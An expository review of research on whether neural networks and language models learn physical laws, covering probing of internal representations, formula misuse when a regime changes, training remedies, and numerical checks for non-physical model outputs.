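$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)+\mathbf a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

Here **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, with an acceleration of 1 towards the star and a time step of 0.2. If its last two positions were (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the formula predicts that the next will be (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

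Liu and colleagues used linear regressions to predict physical quantities from each network's internal activations, to see what the network represented. With a context of two, the regressions recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999, but the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a context of 100, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The researchers call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Ranking the two by accuracy would therefore have favoured the network that represented the force less precisely.

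The short context probably worked only because the task was simpler than the original. Every star in this dataset had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses varied tenfold. Two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass, because a planet can pass through the same two points at the same speed around a light star or a heavy one. Working out the mass requires a third position, which shows how sharply the path bends.

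Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the force test. They showed that a linear regression can find the force inside the Newtonian network, which doesn't establish that the network would predict forces correctly after fine-tuning on a few examples.

### Energy inside a language model

Evidence of this kind also exists for a general language model. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, had Qwen3-14B forecast the motion of three masses connected by springs. The prompt described the system and listed 32 to 512 past positions of each mass. The model then predicted the third mass's position for 32 more steps, receiving the true positions of the other two at every step. Its forecasts improved when the prompt listed more past positions.

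The researchers recorded the model's internal vector just before each prediction and correlated each component with physical quantities. Some components correlated substantially with kinetic energy, potential energy and the difference between them, most strongly in the middle layers. The correlations were stronger when the history was longer and when the forecast succeeded. Random numbers on the same scale as the total energy showed no such correlation.

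Such a correlation can arise without any representation of energy. For a single mass on a spring with displacement *x* = cos *t*, where the mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1, the potential energy is *x*²/2 and the kinetic energy is 1/2 − *x*²/2. A component that stored only the squared displacement would have a correlation of 1 with potential energy and −1 with kinetic energy. Song and colleagues ignore the sign, so both would count as perfect. Three masses are less simple, and the researchers did check the third mass's squared displacement. It correlated more strongly in failed forecasts than in successful ones, the reverse of the pattern for energy, so it can't fully explain the energy correlations. Other combinations of positions, such as the squared gap between two masses, could still explain them.

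The result for total energy is weaker because energy is conserved, so each of the 20 successful trajectories in the analysis has only one value. Among several thousand components, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.7 with 20 independent values, but only about 0.15 with the 640 values from all the time steps. The random control is therefore fair only if it used one random number per trajectory.

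A component can also represent energy perfectly and have no effect on the forecast. The most direct test is to change the component and check whether the forecast changes. If the model uses energy, raising the energy value it represents internally should make the predicted oscillations larger by the amount physics requires. Mishra and colleagues ran this kind of test by disabling attention heads in a smaller Qwen model. Song and colleagues did not, because they considered it unclear how to construct such a change for a physical quantity.

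Instead, they used gradients to calculate how strongly each component influenced the probability of the predicted digits. In the middle layers, components that correlated more with energy also tended to have more influence, but only when the forecast succeeded. This makes it less likely that these components are a by-product. But a component may influence the forecast through other information it carries, such as the phase of the oscillation. The comparison with failed forecasts is also narrow, because in nearly all of them the model predicted an almost constant position.

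### Tables of physical data without units

In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) looked for physical knowledge in neural networks for tabular data, including newer versions of TabPFN. They compared four of these networks with six conventional methods on data generated from 316 physical equations. The networks were the most accurate overall, even against tuned versions of the conventional methods, but their lead was smaller for inputs outside the range of the examples.

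One test of extrapolation used a damped oscillation, like the fading vibration of a plucked string. The networks received 200 exact values from the first two seconds and had to predict the rest up to six seconds. All four reproduced the oscillation within the first two seconds, but their predictions flattened out within about half a period after that. Two settled near zero, where the real oscillation also ends, but zero is also close to the average of an oscillation, so this doesn't necessarily mean they learned the damping.

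The researchers also tested whether the networks benefit from the constraints that units place on a law. Suppose a ball starts with downward speed *v* and falls for time *t* under gravity *g*. The distance is *d* = *vt* + *gt*²/2, which depends on three inputs. Their units involve only metres and seconds, and Buckingham's theorem says that three inputs with two independent units form 3 − 2 = 1 combination without units. Here it is *v*/(*gt*), and the law becomes

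$$\frac{d}{gt^2}=\frac12+\frac{v}{gt}$$

A method that used this structure would only have to learn a straight line in one variable, so its error should depend more on the number of such combinations than on the number of columns. But every network's error followed the number of columns. TabPFN-3 had its largest lead on the 26 equations with no such combination, but these are all simple power laws, which may just be easier to learn.

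Tenachi and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate physical data well but show no sign of using units. The networks received only numbers, so they would have had to infer the unit structure from the data. A language model can read "Time (s)" and "Distance (m)" in its prompt and could explicitly use those units to reduce the problem, but the study didn't include a language model.

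## Do models notice when a familiar formula stops being valid?

Most of the edits discussed so far should not change a model's answer, but some edits should. If the ball in the falling-ball problem falls for sixty seconds instead of six, air resistance matters, and a model that keeps using 4.9*t*² is not sensitive enough to its prompt. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite fault with provably irrelevant details. Tests that use only irrelevant edits can't reveal this insensitivity, since a model that never changed its answer would pass them.

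### One problem in four versions

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, tested 72 mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields. Each mechanism consists of a standard formula, a condition under which it fails, and the formula that should replace it. The researchers wrote every problem in four versions that differ by one sentence:

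- **Inside.** The standard formula is valid.
- **Outside.** One changed condition makes it invalid.
- **Outside with a warning.** An added sentence states that the standard treatment does not hold, but not what replaces it.
- **Outside with the formula.** An added sentence gives the correct formula.

One mechanism is the radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, the change it causes in the Earth's energy balance. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, gives a common approximation for a rise in concentration from $C_0$ to $C$, in watts per square metre:

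$$F=5.35\,\ln\frac{C}{C_0}$$

The growth is logarithmic because carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the radiation at some wavelengths, so additional gas acts mainly at neighbouring ones.

At 280 parts per million (ppm), the forcing rises by 5.35/280 = 0.0191 per ppm. For an increase of 5 ppm, a straight line with this slope gives 0.0955 and the logarithm gives 0.0947, which are less than 1% apart. For a doubling, the line gives 0.0191 × 280 = 5.35, while the logarithm gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.71. The line's value is 44% too high and well above the range of 3.5 to 4.1 in *Carbon Dioxide*, a section of an assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

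Other mechanisms involve similar errors:

| Standard assumption | Changed condition | Standard answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the heat supplied melts snow | The snow is below 0 °C and must warm first | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| Vapour pressure rises in a straight line with temperature | The temperature change is large | 33.5 hPa | 42.5 hPa |
| A particle settles through air as through a continuous fluid | It is about as small as the gaps between molecular collisions | 4.16 μm/s | 7.16 μm/s |
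| A radar displays the true wind speed | The wind exceeds the radar's maximum | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |

The models answered by writing a short program. The researchers ran it and accepted results within 5% of the correct value. The standard formula was off by at most 2% where it was valid and by at least 15% elsewhere, so a model that always used it would pass every problem in the valid range and fail all the others.

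### Accuracy inside and outside the regime

Ran and colleagues tested nine open models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. In all 16 configurations, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the regime where the standard formula is valid than inside it. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers outside the regime were within 2% of the value given by the standard formula. Random errors would rarely be that close, so misuse of the formula explains many of the errors, though not all.

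Harder calculations were probably not the main reason for the lower accuracy on outside problems, because when the prompt stated the formula, outside accuracy was between 8 points below and 14 points above inside accuracy. The warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points.

The failures depended strongly on the mechanism. Every open configuration failed on seven mechanisms, including the growth of methane's forcing with the square root of its concentration. The researchers found no sign that some subfields were harder than others, so success with one formula may be a poor predictor of success with another in the same field.

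Reasoning did not consistently narrow the gap between inside and outside accuracy:

| Model | Gap without reasoning (points) | Gap with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 53.1 |

Reasoning can improve accuracy on both original and altered problems while widening the gap between them. On a separate set of 38 textbook problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27% to 54% on the originals and from 9% to 29% on versions that invalidated the usual method.

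### Rewording compared with a changed condition

In an earlier study, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, the same group (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried both kinds of edit on one collection of problems. They reworded each of 436 textbook problems in five ways. Accuracy changed by less than four points in all 16 configurations, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rewording also changed few individual answers beyond the usual variation between runs. The share of problems with mixed results across rewordings was 0.9 to 1.5 times the share whose result changed between identical runs.

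The researchers also changed one condition in 67 of the problems so that the usual method led to a specific wrong answer. They gave these "traps" to nine configurations, which failed between 3% and 36% of the traps whose original problems they had solved.

One trap looks almost like a rewording of the original, with "east wind" changed to "eastward wind". An east wind blows from the east, while an eastward wind blows towards it. The air is 5 °C warmer for every 100 km further east, and the wind blows at 20 metres per second. An eastward wind therefore brings cooler air, and the temperature changes by −0.001 °C per second. Eight of 27 runs gave +0.001, which is right for an east wind.

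*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in mathematics. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of 279 competition problems, 95% after edits that preserved the method of solution, and 78% after small edits that made the method unusable. The problems in the last group also required harder mathematics, so misuse of familiar methods explains only part of the drop. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 wrong answers and estimated that memorised methods caused about 40% of the errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that models often gave the stock solution to altered versions of classic puzzles.

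In few-shot prediction, the examples could encourage the wrong method. Suppose a prompt lists the forcing at 281, 282, 283, 284 and 285 ppm and asks for the value at 560. A straight line fits all five examples to within 1%, so a model would need to know the physics to realise that the line fails at 560. Evidence on how examples affect such errors is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could mislead it on the altered version. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that such examples generally helped, but accuracy was still more than 30 points lower than on the original problems.

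### Calling a formula invalid and then using it

In the 72-mechanism study, Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, running without reasoning, to state with each solution whether the standard formula was valid. It answered "no" for 32% of outside problems and 6% of inside problems, so its judgements were somewhat informative. But they seemed to have little effect on its calculations. When it got an outside problem wrong, its answer matched the standard formula 53% of the time if it had called the formula invalid, and 52% of the time if it had called it valid.

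This comparison leaves out the correct answers, so it can't show whether the model was right more often when it recognised the problem. A second experiment tested the effect of the judgement more directly by first asking three models whether the formula was valid, then reminding them of their answer whenever they had called it invalid. The reminder changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

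Using a formula after flagging it as invalid can be reasonable. The models had to return a number, and a model without a valid replacement may have no better option. A value 44% too high for a doubling of carbon dioxide is still a better guess than an arbitrary number.

That excuse doesn't cover a trap from the earlier study, which requires no unfamiliar formula. It asks for $w_*$, a typical speed of rising air in a layer of depth *z* = 1,000 metres and temperature *T* = 298 kelvin:

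$$w_*=\left(\frac{g\,z\,F}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here *g* is 9.81 and *F* is the heat flux at the surface. The trap gives the average flux over the layer, 0.67, and states that the flux falls linearly from its surface value to zero at the top. The surface flux is therefore twice the average, or 1.34, which gives a speed of 3.53 metres per second. Using 0.67 as the surface flux gives 2.80, the answer in six of 27 runs. Ran and colleagues describe a response that correctly labelled 0.67 as a layer average and then used it as the surface flux.

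In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured separately whether models notice a changed condition and whether they then answer correctly. They altered competition problems and had a language model judge whether the early part of each solution took the new condition into account. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did so in 82% of its solutions, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without long reasoning. Among the solutions that took the condition into account, QwQ-32B was right only 49% of the time and Qwen2.5 59%, though the uncertainties are large enough that this difference could be chance. In one puzzle, a reasoning model changed "permanently infertile" rabbits to "temporarily infertile" ones, which turned the question back into the famous Fibonacci problem.

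The pattern also appears outside formulas. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) reports that models could correctly identify a source as lying in one prompt but fail to act on that verdict in another.

### Did the models lack the formula?

A model may fail because it doesn't notice the change of regime or because it can't produce the replacement formula. With the warning, the model no longer has to notice the change, but it still has to find the new formula. Since the warning helped so little, getting models to notice the change would probably not fix most of the errors on its own.

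Stating the formula both supplies it and tells the model which one to use. To separate these effects, Ran and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one. On 17 mechanisms, its outside accuracy was 23% without help, 54% with the handbook and 97% with only the right formula. The handbook therefore added 31 points, and removing the need to choose a formula from it added another 43.

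Some models had also learned formulas that they didn't use by default. Instructing models to recall relevant formulas before solving raised Qwen3.5-9B's outside accuracy by 11 points, but Qwen3-8B's by only about one.

To find out what the models could produce, the researchers drew 64 solutions to each of 20 outside problems per mechanism. For 14 mechanisms, Qwen3-8B got none of its 1,280 solutions per mechanism right. It almost never used those formulas, though its weights may still contain some trace of them. The rare successes on other mechanisms were partly luck, because only about half of those programs still gave the right answer when the researchers changed the numbers.

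### What each kind of training repaired

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. Ran and colleagues had the model write eight programs per problem and gave program *i* a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The sign and size of its effect on training depended on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If one program is right, its value is about 2.5, and each wrong program gets −0.35. If all eight are wrong, there is no better attempt to reinforce.

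If each of the eight programs in a group independently has probability *p* of being right, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong programs is $1-(1-p)^8-p^8$. This is 57% when *p* is 10%, 8% when *p* is 1%, and zero when the model never succeeds.

The researchers counted a mechanism as learned if outside accuracy reached 50% after training. Among the mechanisms Qwen3-8B usually failed at first, it learned all ten for which more than 10% of its initial attempts were right, but only six of the 32 for which fewer than 0.5% were right.

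Fine-tuning on worked examples made later reinforcement learning more effective. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the correct formula, collected programs that solved the problem, and fine-tuned the model on those programs paired with prompts that omitted the formula. They randomly assigned each mechanism zero, one, two or four examples, so easier mechanisms are unlikely to explain the benefit. With one example, average outside accuracy was 3% after fine-tuning and 55% after reinforcement learning. Supplying the formula as a sentence instead of a program had no clear benefit.

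The student model wrote programs without the correct formula in its prompt. The teacher, a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, had the formula in its prompt. Distillation moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. On seven mechanisms that the student had never solved, accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. It stayed at 0% when the teacher's prompt contained no formula or the wrong one.

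| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mechanisms tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 14 never solved before | 13 stayed unlearned in every run |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 17 that reinforcement learning alone had not repaired, each trained twice | Learned in 16 of 26 cases with examples and 0 of 8 without |
| Distillation | 7 never solved before, but solvable with the formula | 5 learned |

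The effect of worked examples is less certain for other models. In a replication with Ministral 3 8B, the examples raised accuracy by 50 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −20 to 94.

After reinforcement learning on answers alone, Qwen3-8B was more accurate but worse at judging whether the standard formula was valid, even for mechanisms it had learned. For some mechanisms, a model can answer correctly without making this judgement. The logarithmic law, for example, also holds for small increases in carbon dioxide, so a model that always uses it doesn't need to check whether a linear approximation is good enough. Adding a reward for correct judgements improved the model's judgements, including on mechanisms absent from training.

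### Frontier models with reasoning

Strong models that reason first almost solved the textbook traps. The table shows accuracy on 46 traps that the researchers held out of training, and on the original problems:

| Model | Reasoning | Original problems | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | yes | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 71.7% | 71.0% |
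| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 69.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | no | 64.7% | 54.9% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 did about as well on the traps as on the originals, so the changed conditions can't explain most of its errors. But on the mechanism problems, its accuracy was 12 points lower outside the regime than inside it. The paper's abstract attributes the drop of 13 to 57 points to frontier models, but that range comes from the 16 open configurations.

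The scores of 97% and 99% may somewhat overstate the models' ability. In the earlier study, Ran and colleagues kept a trap only if a frontier model could solve it by careful reasoning, and GPT-5.5 had proposed most of the traps. The later study also doesn't report how frontier models with reasoning performed on the 72 mechanisms, where the weaker models had their largest drops.

Strong models also failed in a test with invented laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a world in which every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the rule from observations and then apply it. None of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model treated energy as the quantity that decays.

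One observation shows why that is wrong. A spring's swing shrank from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds, which matches the rule, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. If the spring's energy had fallen by 1% per second, the swing would still have been 6.1 centimetres, because the energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

Zhang's test was harder than the textbook traps because the models had to discover the rule themselves. In eight of the 15 trials they had already failed to state the rule correctly, so some of the wrong sizes may come from an incorrect rule rather than a return to ordinary physics. In a simpler invented world, where force was proportional to speed instead of acceleration, the models never reverted to the standard law in 45 numerical predictions.

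## How can a non-physical output be detected?

Ran and colleagues could recognise a misused formula because they knew the right one. Someone who asks a model for an unmeasured quantity has no known correct answer to compare with, but can still check whether the model's answer breaks a known constraint. Each check below compares a number computed from the model's predictions with a tolerance τ that allows for rounding and noise.

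### Four checks on the predictions themselves

**Bounds.** If a quantity must lie between *L* and *U*, the size of a violation is

$$v=\max(0,\;L-\hat y,\;\hat y-U)$$

For the falling ball's distance, the lower bound is zero, so a prediction of −0.1 metres gives *v* = 0.1. Some bounds depend on the query. Air can only slow the ball, so after six seconds it can't have fallen further than the 176.4 metres it would fall in a vacuum, and a prediction of 178.2 metres exceeds that bound by 1.8 metres. Automatically changing −0.1 to 0 would remove the evidence of an error without improving the model's other answers.

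**Conservation.** The amount of a conserved quantity in a region can change only through what flows in, what flows out, and any source inside. Singha (2025), in *Learning Under Laws*, uses this balance to keep neural networks that solve physical equations from creating mass or energy. For a region containing an amount *M*, the residual is

$$r=\frac{M_{\text{end}}-M_{\text{start}}}{\Delta t}-\text{inflow}+\text{outflow}-\text{source}$$

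Suppose a tank holds 100 kg of water, gains 3 kg per minute and loses 1 kg per minute. A model predicts that it will hold 125 kg after ten minutes, an average gain of 2.5 kg per minute. The residual is the predicted gain minus the inflow plus the outflow, or 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 0.5, so the prediction includes half a kilogram per minute that the flows don't account for. If the outflow feeds a second tank, the flow between the two cancels when their residuals are added. Singha uses this cancellation to show that a quantity conserved in every region is conserved overall. But a quantity can be conserved overall without being conserved in every region. A residual of −0.5 in the second tank would cancel the 0.5 in the first, so each tank needs its own check.

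A residual is informative only if the model predicted all of its terms. If a program calculates the final mass from the flows, the residual is zero even when the flows are wrong.

**Shape.** For predictions at equally spaced inputs, a rising curve has no negative first differences, and a curve that bends upwards has no negative second differences:

$$\hat y_{i+1}-\hat y_i\ge 0,\qquad \hat y_{i+1}-2\hat y_i+\hat y_{i-1}\ge 0$$

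Suppose a model predicts that a dropped ball will have fallen 176, 240 and 300 metres after six, seven and eight seconds. The first differences are 64 and 60, so the ball keeps falling. The second difference is −4, so it slows down, which a ball dropped in still air wouldn't do. Yet all three predictions are within 5% of the vacuum values.

The tolerance matters because second differences amplify small errors. Rounding to the nearest metre can shift a second difference by up to 2, which can't explain −4. But if each prediction varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the second difference has a standard deviation of 2√6 = 4.9, and a value of −4 could easily arise by chance.

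**Limiting cases.** Sometimes the right answer is known at an extreme, even if it is unknown in between:

$$|\hat f(x)-f_{\text{limit}}(x)|\le\tau\quad\text{for } x \text{ near the limit}$$

The distance must be zero at the moment of release. If air resistance limits a ball to 40 metres per second, the predictions for 60 and 61 seconds should differ by 40 metres. A model that still uses 4.9*t*² will give a difference of 593 metres. The bounds and shape checks wouldn't reveal this mistake, because 4.9*t*² is positive, rises, bends upwards, and never exceeds the vacuum distance.

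### Changing the units

The fifth check asks the same question in different units. The user converts every distance in the prompt from metres to feet, asks again, and converts the answer back:

$$u=|\hat y_{\text{m}}-0.3048\,\hat y_{\text{ft}}|$$

The five example distances become 16.08, 64.30, 144.69, 257.22 and 401.90 feet. Suppose the model answers 176 metres to the first prompt and 560 feet to the second. Since 560 feet is 170.7 metres, *u* is 5.3 metres.

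This tests prompt sensitivity, because the rewritten prompt describes the same fall and so has the same correct answer. It also tests physical consistency, because the ball can't have fallen both 176 and 170.7 metres. Even without knowing the true distance, the user can tell that at least one answer is off by at least 2.65 metres, because the two errors must add up to at least 5.3 metres.

Each prompt needs several runs, as in any test of prompt sensitivity. The converted numbers need enough digits that rounding can't explain the gap. Temperatures need care because Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points. It can also help to try centimetres, because converting metres to centimetres only moves the decimal point, while converting to feet changes almost every digit. If only the feet version changes the prediction, the new digits are a more likely cause than the mention of another unit.

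A model can pass this test and still be wrong. The regression line fitted to the five drops passes because it predicts the same distance from both prompts, 142.1 metres from the first and 466.2 feet from the second. But its prediction implies that the ball slows down in mid-air.

A probe of a model's internal vectors, like the one Mishra and colleagues trained, might flag a risky prompt before the model answers. Unlike these five checks, though, it can't show that a particular answer breaks a physical law.

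### What a pass means

If a model's predictions follow the curve 4.9*t*² + 3 sin(2π*t*), they are exactly right at every whole second, because the sine is zero there. Any number of checks at whole seconds will pass, but they show only that the predictions are right at those points. At 0.75 seconds the curve gives −0.24 metres, which is impossible, and this one violation proves that the curve is non-physical.

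*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* shows how this asymmetry works in practice. One language model (the creator) wrote each material law as a program, a second copy (the inspector) judged it against nine physical constraints, and the researchers then tested it numerically. One test resembles the change of units. It rotates the deformed material and checks that the stored energy stays the same, because the energy can't depend on the direction from which someone looks at it. Another test deforms the material in small steps, returns it to its starting shape, and compares the net work with the total work:

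$$\eta=\frac{\left|\sum_k\delta W_k\right|}{\sum_k|\delta W_k|}\le 0.01$$

An elastic material should return all of the work done to stretch it. If stretching takes 10 joules and the material returns 9.7, η (the difference divided by the sum) is 0.3/19.7, or 1.5%, and the program fails.

Many of the tests used about 35 deformations for rubber and brain tissue, and about 53 for skin, which is stiffer along its fibres. The extra deformations for skin came from a third loop. The researchers added it because the original loops deformed the material only within a plane, so they couldn't reveal certain errors in how the skin models responded to shear out of that plane.

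They argue that their tests would rarely miss a violation, because the energy functions are smooth and a violation would spread over a whole region. This argument is weaker for few-shot predictions, since each value may come from a separate prompt and neighbouring values need not form a smooth curve. A series of passed tests can still put an upper limit on the likely rate of violations, as the next section explains.

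A detected violation is definitive only for the exact condition tested. The researchers' stability test includes small deformations that change the material's volume, although the materials in the study can't change volume. A program could fail this stricter test and still describe a stable material, so some rejected programs may have been physically acceptable. The pass rates could therefore be too low, although the researchers conclude that they can only be too generous because every detected violation is definitive.

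### An inspector with and without tools

The study used Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. In one version, the inspector could run the numerical tests itself but was told to do so only when unsure. The table shows what share of the approved programs passed all the tests. Without an inspector, every working program counts as approved.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
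| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| With inspector, no tools | 95% | 60% |
| With inspector and tools | 93% | 83% |

Each percentage comes from about 120 programs. Even if the programs were independent, chance could explain the differences between the three Opus figures, and Kimi's rise from 47% to 60% is borderline. Kimi's jump to 83% is much too large to be chance. So the evidence that tools helped Kimi is strong, but the evidence that a second opinion without tools helped either model is weaker than the paper suggests.

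When the two inspectors had tools, Opus usually ran one or two tests, while Kimi ran all of them or none. Opus sometimes approved a faulty program because it was wrongly confident and didn't test the relevant constraint. Without tools, Opus also raised many false alarms, and 97% of the rejected programs that the researchers tested passed. Kimi's rejections were more reliable. Of the programs it rejected, 63% failed the tests when it had no tools and 80% failed when it had them.

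The tools were the same tests the researchers used to judge the final programs. Running every test on every program and discarding the failures would have guaranteed a 100% pass rate. The researchers didn't do this because they wanted to measure the language models' own judgement. Someone who only wants physically valid predictions has no reason to let a model decide when to run a quick numerical check.

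### What a physics score hides

To compare models, researchers often combine several violations into one score. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSolver*, had seven AI models write programs that simulate 168 scenes, such as rising smoke and colliding billiard balls. The models knew which quantities to record, but not which physical laws the researchers would check. For each scene, the researchers typically computed three to five violation errors $e_i$, scaled so that they have no units. They converted each error to a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means no measured violation, and averaged the *M* scores:

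$$P=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i$$

This physics score makes up half of the final score. The other half comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which judges 20 frames of the resulting video. A program that fails to run scores zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 48.7 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 46.7. Bad physics is only part of the reason these scores are low, since 18% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 21% of Opus 5's produced no valid simulation. Among the simulations that ran, both models averaged about 59.

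One of GPT-5.6 Sol's simulations shows what an average can hide. In it, one billiard ball sets off a chain of collisions:

| Check | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Balls don't overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Total momentum changes only through outside forces | 1.0 | 0 |
| Each ball's movement matches its velocity | 0.101 | 0.949 |
| Forces between the balls cancel | 0 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues report the errors and a physics score of 73.7. The individual scores in the table are those that reproduce this total. The simulation failed the momentum check completely but lost only a quarter of its physics score. It scored 99.5 for appearance, which raised its final score to 86.6.

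The failed check also doesn't show which output was wrong. It compares the change in momentum with the outside forces the program recorded, so the balls may have moved incorrectly or the program may have recorded the wrong forces.

A simulation can also get a perfect physics score when almost nothing in it moves. In one scene, moving air should spin a wind turbine and leave a spiral of smoke behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol's turbine barely moved, so both sides of each balance were close to zero and the physics score was 100. In another scene, a stone arch should stay standing. One model's arch collapsed and another's stood, but their physics scores were almost identical because no check tested whether the arch was still standing.

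Few-shot predictions can also pass these checks trivially, because mode collapse doesn't necessarily violate any bound. Reporting each violation separately would keep a good average from hiding a violated physical law, but it wouldn't detect a turbine that failed to turn. Detecting that requires checking whether the expected event happened.

### When data obey Ohm's law too exactly

Data can also look suspicious because they fit a law too well. Suppose a laboratory measures voltage *V*, current *I* and resistance *R* with three separate instruments. Ohm's law gives the residual

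$$r=R-\frac{V}{I}$$

If the instruments show 0.913 volts, 8.46 amperes and 0.110 ohms, *V*/*I* is 0.108 and the residual is 0.002 ohms. Every instrument has some noise, so small residuals like this are normal. Thousands of rows with a residual of zero would suggest that someone had calculated one column from the other two.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, used this idea to compare generated data with real measurements. In an earlier experiment, members of the group had short-circuited a low-voltage circuit containing protective diodes (components that conduct mainly in one direction). For the new study, they asked GPT-5.2 to write scripts that generate such data. One prompt gave only the supply ratings and basic equipment, while the other also included the experimental procedure. The table shows the averages for a 2.5-volt supply:

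| | Voltage (V) | Current (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.913 | 8.46 |
| Script from the basic prompt | 2.50 | 50.0 |
| Script from the full procedure | 0.054 | 4.89 |

The typical Ohm's law residual was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms in the measured data and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is about the size of a computer's rounding error. Kimuya and colleagues call this "a physical impossibility" and conclude that GPT-5.2 applied Ohm's law as algebra instead of as a relation between independent measurements.

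The basic prompt asked for "computed short resistance", so the script divided voltage by current. This makes the residual zero apart from rounding, however noisy the voltage and current are. A zero residual shows that the script followed the instruction, and a careful engineer's script would have given the same result.

The measured residual is harder to explain. The paper says the measured resistance was also calculated from voltage and current. If so, noise in the two readings can't create a gap, because the same noisy values appear on both sides of the comparison. Something else must have created it, perhaps lost digits. Cutting 0.1079 ohms to 0.10 introduces an error of about 0.008 ohms. The measured power also equals voltage times current to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so the same reasoning would make the real data look fake.

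Kimuya and colleagues found residuals of about 10⁻¹⁵ ohms even when they asked for the numbers without a script. They take this as proof that the problem lies in the language model. But to produce such a small residual, a model would have to write each resistance correctly to about 15 decimal places. It is more likely that software calculated the column in that case too.

### Which findings survive

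The paper's basic prompt asked for data as if measured by a sensor rated for 20 amperes, yet the script generated 50 amperes. A simple bounds check against the sensor's rating would have revealed this error. The full procedure gave GPT-5.2 much more information, but its average voltage was still 17 times too low.

The noise was unrealistic as well. In the measured data, successive voltages had a correlation of 0.47, because real sensors and circuits don't change instantly. In the data from the basic prompt's script, the correlation was 0.05. The full-procedure script produced currents with extreme outliers. Their kurtosis, a measure of how common outliers are, was 65, compared with 0.6 for the measured currents and 0 for a normal distribution.

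Other findings are less convincing. In the full-procedure data, voltage fell as current rose, which the paper calls impossible for a resistor, but that is true only if the resistance is constant. Suppose a 1-volt source has an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms. If the short circuit has a resistance of 0.01 ohms, the current is 9.1 amperes and the voltage across the short is 0.09 volts. If its resistance rises to 0.02 ohms, the current falls to 8.3 amperes and the voltage rises to 0.17 volts. Changes in contact resistance could therefore produce the negative correlation without violating any physical law.

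The paper's strictest test uses a "Modified Ohm's Law", which builds on the lead author's earlier work:

$$V=IR+nV_T\ln\frac{I}{I_s}$$

The logarithm describes the diodes, where $V_T$ = 0.026 volts at room temperature and *n* and $I_s$ are fitted constants. When the researchers fitted this law to their measurements, *R*² was −0.06 for the 2.5-volt supply and −0.03 for a 5-volt supply. The law's predictions were about right on average, but predicting the average voltage every time would have been slightly more accurate.

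The fitted resistance was 0.001 ohms, the lowest value the researchers allowed. At 8.46 amperes, it accounts for less than 0.01 volts of the 0.913-volt total, and the diodes account for the rest. Elsewhere the paper describes the circuit as mainly resistive, which doesn't agree with the reference law.

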